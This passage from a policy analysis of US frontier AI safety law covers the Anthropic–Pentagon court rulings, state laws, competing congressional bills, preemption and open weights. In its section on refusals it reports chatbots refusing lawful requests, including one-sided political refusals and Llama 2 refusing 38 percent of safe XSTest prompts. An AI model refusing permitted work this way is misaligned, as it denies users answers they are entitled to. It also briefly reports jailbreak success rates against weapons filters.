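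But a contract dispute can't easily explain why a contractor should stop using Claude for civilian work. Lin also quoted a Pentagon memo that attributed the increased risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which is hard to reconcile with the majority's view that speech played no part. The government told Lin it worried that Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever the contract said. She took this as a concession that signing the contract would not have protected the company.

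Lin and the majority also applied different legal tests. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures, Lin required the government to prove that it would have taken them anyway. The majority asked Anthropic to prove that speech was the cause. A safety regulator would usually have some technical reason for its actions, so the choice of test could easily decide the case.

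Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, according to Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*. Morse expects the full court to take the case because the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

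### How a broad definition gives officials power

In 2018, Congress passed the supply chain law at issue in the D.C. Circuit case. It lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that might sabotage a product, steal data or "otherwise manipulate" how the product works. Anthropic argued that the law was meant for hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that manipulating a product can simply mean controlling it, even without bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026), she thought the surrounding text favoured a narrower meaning, limited to deceptive and subversive acts.

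Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk just by being willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The computer industry association CCIA says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turned a safeguard against foreign espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement".

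The 2018 law has nothing to do with speech or AI safety. A future administration could read a loosely worded safety law just as broadly and use it against a company whose politics it dislikes, or against a developer for being too cautious, as happened to Anthropic. People who want strong safety policies therefore have as much reason as free-speech advocates to want narrow definitions.

### Section 141 of the Great American AI Act

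The Great American AI Act's only response to this problem is a study. Section 141 requires the commerce secretary to examine how the government encourages or pressures AI companies to moderate content or limit expression. The report must recommend legislation, including transparency requirements and oversight, that would give people redress against unlawful censorship of AI platforms.

A study could still be useful. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost partly because they lacked evidence that government pressure had caused particular moderation decisions, and a good record of contacts between officials and companies would help. But section 141 doesn't ban anything or give anyone a new right to sue. Commerce is also the wrong department to do the study, because it issued the June export order and includes CAISI, which would license the auditors. It would be investigating its own conduct, and by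 the time it reported, officials might already have been using the new powers for a year or more. An inspector general or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would be more independent.

### Lawful answers lost to refusals

Government pressure matters more if models already refuse many lawful requests, and the evidence on this varies by subject. In early 2024 the Future of Free Speech, a think tank, gave leading chatbots 140 prompts chosen to be controversial, and they refused more than 40 percent. Most of the chatbots would not write a post opposing transgender women's participation in women's sports, but most would write one supporting it. These results are weak evidence about ordinary use, and the models tested are now very old. They do show that a company can favour one side of a political argument without any safety law.

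Models have also refused harmless questions that sound dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 safe prompts, such as how to "kill" a computer program that has stopped responding. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38 percent of them. The model was reacting to alarming words instead of to what the user wanted, so these refusals had nothing to do with anyone's opinion.

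Filters aimed at weapons seem to block far fewer ordinary requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters designed mainly to stop models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The filters cut the success rate of simulated jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, while refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on real traffic for a later version. The two refusal figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that better filters can protect against weapons misuse while blocking much less lawful speech.

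A low average rate of mistaken refusals can still place a heavy burden on a few people. If biologists ask 1 percent of all questions and receive every mistaken refusal, an overall rate of 0.05 percent means that the model wrongly refuses 5 percent of their questions. Something like this may have happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the CDC to adapt the model to the agency's work.

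The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene during a conversation. The version for national security agencies has a monitor that scores prompts for risk but can't block an answer. A developer can therefore restore many of the answers lost to safeguards by giving vetted users a less restricted model. This helps universities and government laboratories more than it helps independent researchers or curious students, who have no institution to vouch for them.

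A law limited to catastrophic risk gives officials no proper reason to ask about a model's views on sports or presidents. If an agency writes to a developer about these subjects, a court should be suspicious. Removing a model's weapons filter would not make it fairer about politics, because political refusals mostly come from the developer's own policies and training.

### Safeguards against misuse

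The first protection is a narrow definition of risk, like those in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. A law that let officials act against any model that "threatens public safety" would give them much more room to treat an unpopular answer as a danger. Legislators should also avoid adding a catch-all term to a list of dangers. The word "manipulate" caused so much trouble in the Pentagon case partly because it was a catch-all at the end of a list.

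A safety law should also bar the agency from considering the views expressed by a model, its developer or the developer's staff when it decides on an audit, licence, contract or release. The ban should expressly cover criticism of the government's AI policy. To enforce the ban, Congress could adopt the test Lin used. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for a decision, the agency would have to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway.

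Pretexts are easier to spot when agencies publish their reasons. An agency that delays a model could publish the risk it found, the test that revealed it and what the company must do to get approval. It could redact sensitive details, as long as the company and a judge saw the full version. Agencies could also log their contacts with developers about model answers and publish the log after a few months. This would help users trace a model's answers to government pressure, the kind of link the plaintiffs in *Murthy* failed to prove.

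Court review works only if it is quick and the judge looks closely at the evidence. Anthropic got a temporary order 27 days after the ban, but a final judgment took six months. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in an active military conflict. According to MeriTalk, the court also found that Anthropic "does not show that its speech has been chilled".

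Judges will probably defer to the military in wartime whatever Congress writes. A civilian safety agency has a weaker claim to deference, and Congress could tell courts to decide the facts for themselves. The two courts also disagreed about when a company must get a hearing, so the law should settle that too. It could require notice and a hearing before any penalty, except in emergencies. An emergency order might lapse after seven days unless a judge extended it.

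Finally, Congress could let companies and users claim damages from the agency instead of the individual official. That would avoid the personal immunity that defeated the NRA's claim, and a user could sue without proving that the pressure would happen again.

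## How actual laws and bills strike the balance

By early December 2026, three states had enacted laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, while Congress had considered many proposals and passed none. The federal proposals became stricter during the year. In June, the leading House draft relied on publication and audits, but by December the three main bills all proposed letting the government block a dangerous model.

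The table compares the main laws, bills and voluntary agreements on the three aims. The ratings are rough judgements. Drag is high when a company has to wait for somebody's approval, and speech exposure is high when an official can influence a model's answers or keep them from the public.

| Instrument | How it would reduce risk | Likely drag | Speech exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act (law) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Low | Some, because companies must publish |
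| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Safety frameworks, transparency, incident reports | Low | Some, for the same reason |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Similar duties, plus licensed auditors | Low to moderate | Some, and officials also license the auditors |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Audits, regular risk assessments, emergency orders | Low to moderate, but high under an order | High if officials use an order |
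| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations by private auditors, a power to block, no binding federal standards | Similar | Similar |
| Senator Warner's access proposals | Government testing before release | Between none and 45 days for each release | Low on paper, though delay gives officials influence |
| Senate leaders' talks | A duty of care and a power to block | Hard to predict | High for the power to block |
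| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls and outside audits | Low | Low in law, though informal pressure is possible |
| MONITOR Act (Senate bill) | Government approval before each release | High | Highest, because it licenses releases |
| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Government testing, binding standards, limits on the pace of development | Highest | High for the power to block, low for the limits on pace |
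| EU code of practice | Risk assessment, security, incident reports | Low to moderate | Some, because it covers harmful manipulation |

### The laws in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53, and the rewrite dropped the ban. From January 1, 2027, large developers must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

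Illinois SB 315 is also law. The state legislature passed it shortly before the June draft in Congress, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) lists Illinois with California and New York as states that have enacted frontier laws. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

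This similarity is partly a result of which bills failed. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Such laws should slow companies down very little. They probably also don't reduce risk much at first, since a company that already publishes a framework can carry on as before. Their main value is that a company can't quietly stop following its framework when a model does badly in its tests, and that officials hear about accidents.

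### Auditors and emergency orders in the House bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in early June. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office describes duties close to those in SB 53, including incident reports within 15 days. The draft would also require large developers to hire licensed auditors. It would protect whistleblowers and authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.

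In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. He said Congress had to keep up with AI "without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's duties increase with a developer's size:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
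- Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outsider every year to check that they do.
- Very large developers must also retain a licensed auditor, who reports at least every six months on whether the company is keeping catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

None of these audits has to finish before a model goes on sale, so they should take staff time without causing much delay.

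Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard could permit a great deal of danger. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the precautions would be acceptable. Many people would refuse that bet, especially those who would bear the harm but get little of the benefit. Two honest auditors could also disagree completely about both the expected benefits and the risk.

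The emergency power is stronger. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would let the commerce secretary suspend the release, internal use or even development of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure works like this:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary finding of danger. The company must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
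2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before then, the secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew that order after making a new finding.
4. Once there is a final order, the company can challenge it in a federal court in Washington, which must hear the case quickly.

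A company could therefore lose a model for up to 45 days before a judge reviewed the order, though it could sue earlier to challenge the law itself as unconstitutional. If the model earned $20 million a day, the company would lose $900 million in that time. The deadlines and written reasons are much better than the treatment Anthropic got in June 2026, when a confidential letter restricted its models. But the company has to bring the lawsuit, and the judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Both requirements make the power harder to justify if officials use it because of what a model can explain.

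The commerce secretary, a political appointee, would also have the final say. The bill creates an under secretary for AI security, whom the secretary must consult but can overrule.

One clause in the July bill could protect companies from improvised restrictions. It would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could challenge in court any order that bypassed the procedure. However, an official could try to avoid the clause by citing another reason, such as ordinary export control.

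### One federal rule in exchange for state powers

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The main bargain proposed in Congress has been that developers accept federal duties and, in return, no longer have to follow state laws on the same subject.

The first major attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of them, which the House passed in 2025 without creating a federal safety standard in their place. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

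President Trump then tried to get some of the same result without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws and asked officials to draft a federal law that would displace conflicting state ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still had to comply with SB 53 when it took effect a few weeks later.

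| Proposal | State laws it would displace | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium (2025) | Most laws regulating AI | Ten years |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Laws specifically about developing AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Rules for developers on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | No end date |
| FRONTIER Act (revised), MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act | None that are stricter than the federal rules | Does not apply |

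The July bill offered a fair amount in return to someone mainly concerned about catastrophe. It had a shorter deadline for incident reports than SB 53, and it added compulsory audits and a power to stop a dangerous model. State attorneys general who opted in could still receive reports and sue to enforce the federal duties, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026).

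But the bill preempted more state law than it replaced. Its federal duties covered only developers above the usual compute threshold, while its preemption clause covered anyone who builds an AI model. A developer just below the threshold would have had no federal duty to report an accident, and no state could have imposed one.

This gap would have widened as training became more efficient. If algorithms keep getting six times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need less than 1/200 of that in three years (6^3 = 216). The bill let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, and its preemption clause had no end date, so only Congress could have fixed the problem.

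Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI reached a similar verdict on the June draft in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written. The three-year limit weakens that objection because states would eventually get their powers back, but three years is a long time in this field, and Congress could extend the preemption before it expired.

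The July bill also dropped the whistleblower protections in the June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that employees could lose their jobs for reporting an incident through the bill's confidential channel. California's protections would probably have survived, since retaliation against staff isn't one of the three subjects on which the bill displaces state law. Employees in states without such a law would have had less protection.

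### What it costs to follow several state laws

By late 2026, a company that trains frontier models had three state laws on catastrophic risk to follow. Supporters of preemption say that companies can't develop AI under fifty different sets of rules, and they often cite the number of state AI bills, which exceeded 1,000 in 2025. That number is weak evidence about frontier developers, because most of the bills never became law and most have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

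If state laws have similar requirements, a company can mostly follow the strictest version everywhere. New York requires an incident report within 72 hours and California within 15 days, so a company that reports to both within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Suppose writing a safety framework takes 2,000 hours and adapting it to each additional state takes 200. Three states would take 2,400 hours and fifty would take 11,800, about seven people's work for a year. That would be a minor burden for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing, but a larger one for a small company.

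The burden on companies could grow quickly if states start to require different tests. If three states each demanded 30 days of access to a model before release, the delay would be 30 days if they all tested at the same time, but 90 days if each waited for the last one to finish. States could also adopt conflicting definitions, so that a company couldn't comply with one state's law without breaking another's.

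CSIS found that successful state laws resemble each other, which answers most of the complaint about current laws but not the worry about future ones. Congress could address that worry more narrowly by barring states from requiring their own tests before release while leaving them free to demand reports.

There are also reasons for a single federal rule besides reducing paperwork. Federal agencies have classified information about foreign spies and weapons that state offices can't see. Companies also usually release the same model nationwide, so legislators in California or New York can end up making policy for people who can't vote for them. But three states have legislated while Congress has not, and banning state laws would leave people less protected if the federal replacement were weak or late.

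### Pre-release access and the Senate talks

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed giving the government access to frontier models before release, for at least 21 days in one version and 45 in another. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected to the 45-day version. Either version would delay releases much less if the government tested models while companies were still doing their own testing.

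Cruz also took part in talks on a broader bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. They called this a duty of care. Stan reported that the draft would also override state AI laws.

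A duty of care enforced this way would be more predictable than one enforced through lawsuits, because a company could learn what the department expected before an accident. But "reasonable steps" is vague, and the secretary could ask some companies for proof much more often than others. The bill would need to limit when officials may ask, or they could use it to pressure a company over its politics.

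The senators couldn't agree on how far their bill should go. In mid-September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) still described the bill as the most likely route to a law that year. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not introduce a bill before the November election.

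### The White House accord and the European code

On the day that report appeared, Nvidia and five AI developers signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord has no penalties, so in theory it should slow developers less than any other arrangement in the table. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

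Companies can still find a voluntary deadline hard to refuse. The government can restrict exports, cancel contracts and ask a company to delay a release, and it did all three in 2026. Hashim and colleagues say a Senate bill requiring approval for each release would, in effect, formalize the administration's current approach. If so, American developers already face some of the delay and risk to speech that come with a licensing system, but without its deadlines or right of appeal.

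The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Developers of these models must write a safety framework, assess each model, secure its weights and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

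In practice, this is closer to SB 53 than the phrase "European-style regulations" suggests. A developer sends its model report to the EU's AI Office but doesn't need approval before release. But the AI Office can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which no American state law on frontier models allows. The code also differs from SB 53 by including harmful manipulation among the risks developers must assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An American law that included manipulation would be much harder to defend under the First Amendment.

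### Stricter bills after the election

Democrats won both houses of Congress from Republicans in November 2026 and will take control in January. On November 19, House members Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A federal floor sets minimum duties nationwide and lets states add stricter ones.

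Two weeks later there were three serious bills: a full draft of the SAFE AI Act, a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

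The bills differ in who tests the models and what they require of developers. Under the MONITOR Act, private organisations would evaluate each model, and a company couldn't release it without approval. The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on private organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before public release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

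Evaluators who work inside a company could cause less delay than outside ones because they can start during training. They would also see much confidential work and talk to staff every day, which would help them find problems early but also give them many chances to comment informally on the model's outputs.

The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to address the speed of AI development directly. CAISI could make companies set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they use to develop models. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

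Such a limit is the clearest case of a rule that deliberately gives up some of the lead over China to gain time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous automated research is and whether people use the time well. The limit has very little to do with speech, since it restricts how fast a company improves its models, not what the models output.

The draft's timing is a serious weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after the bill became law, but most other duties would start 18 months later. Officials could therefore stop models well before they had the standards and test results that would help them use that power sensibly.

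### What developers, campaigners and the parties want

The largest developers have generally wanted one national standard, but they disagree about its content. A leak in October revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would have let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control.

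Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. A bill can have that effect if it sets a demanding test for blocking a model and makes its own procedure the only way to block one. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

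Safety groups object above all to companies writing their own rules. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. The coalition also urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the conservative Institute for Family Studies and left-leaning groups such as Public Citizen. In a separate set of principles, ARI asks for a fair and clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model in the most serious cases, which free-speech advocates could partly support.

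Libertarians are more worried about who would hold these powers. The Cato Institute's objections to industry capture and case-by-case decisions apply most strongly to the MONITOR Act, which would require permission for every release. A law limited to incident reports would raise few of these concerns.

Neither party has a single position. Among Republicans, Trump wants a light national standard and fewer state laws, and Cruz has long warned against burdening developers. But Obernolte sponsored a bill that provides for emergency orders, and Maloy said she liked the SAFE AI Act partly because it "leaves room for Utah" and other states to set their own safeguards. Democrats have moved away from preemption. Trahan backed it in June and July, then left it out of her December bill. She was still talking to Obernolte, who had not formally joined the new version.

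### Open weights and the power to block

The three aims conflict most clearly over giving the government power to block a model's release. That power may be the only way to stop a developer determined to release a dangerous model, but it can also delay American products and keep lawful answers from the public.

The effect of a suspension order on the US lead depends on how many companies it covers. Suppose the government suspends the best American model for 90 days, and the next-best American developer is 30 days behind. The US lead falls by at most 30 days, because the second company's model takes the first one's place. If the danger comes from an ability that every leading model is about to acquire, officials would have to suspend them all, and the lead could fall by the full 90 days. A power to block careless companies therefore threatens the lead much less than a power to block all models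 at a given level of capability.

Once a company has published a model's weights, no emergency order can recall the copies, so officials who want to stop a dangerous open model have to act before publication, when a restriction is hardest to defend under the First Amendment. The July FRONTIER Act instead treated releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification, which means the developer must publish a new report but doesn't need permission.

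The industry has mostly opposed stronger limits. When the Trump administration considered restricting open-weight models in July, Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign. Masnick argues that Anthropic's own proposals would ban most of what makes open models useful. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, noting that Chinese models have become the world's default choice. A safe harbour would help the United States compete for users, but it would need an exception for the most dangerous models to avoid giving away the US lead in capability.

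### Incident reports and security

The aims conflict much less over incident reports, because a short confidential report delays nothing and doesn't stop the public from reading anything it otherwise would have. Under the July FRONTIER Act, any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. A company that discovered Chinese spies had copied a model would therefore have to tell officials within 72 hours, whereas SB 53 ordinarily doesn't require companies to report such a theft.

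The bill would let any state attorney general opt in to receive the reports, but sharing them too widely could undermine their value. A report on a stolen model or an unrepaired flaw would help an attacker, and if fifty offices held copies, a foreign intelligence service could target the one with the weakest security. Congress could have the states receive a summary first and the details once the company had fixed the problem.

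A duty to secure weights is also compatible with all three aims, as long as developers remain free to publish their weights. Yet the proposals do less about security than about disclosure, which is surprising from legislators who say their main worry is China. Both the June draft and the July FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they protect their weights and to follow their own plans, much as SB 53 does. The June draft would also have ordered a study of whether existing protections are good enough.

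Audits fall somewhere in between. They take up researchers' time, and an auditor who can see everything is another target for spies. The July bill reduces this danger by letting companies require their annual auditors to work on site and copy nothing.

### What changes in January 2027

Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to replace him and has proposed her own framework.

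Democratic control makes a federal floor more likely to pass the House than it was in 2026, but doesn't make one likely to become law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a floor would need Republican support, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Trump has said he doesn't mind guardrails, but his administration has pressed for preemption since 2025.

Leaving state laws in place also gives developers less reason to support a federal law and more reason to lobby against it. The earlier bargain exempted them from state duties in exchange for accepting federal ones, but under the December bills they would have both. Preemption may well return as a condition of Republican votes. If it does, a narrow version would sacrifice the least safety. It would displace only state rules that a federal duty replaces, cover only the developers with that duty, and expire unless Congress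 renewed it.
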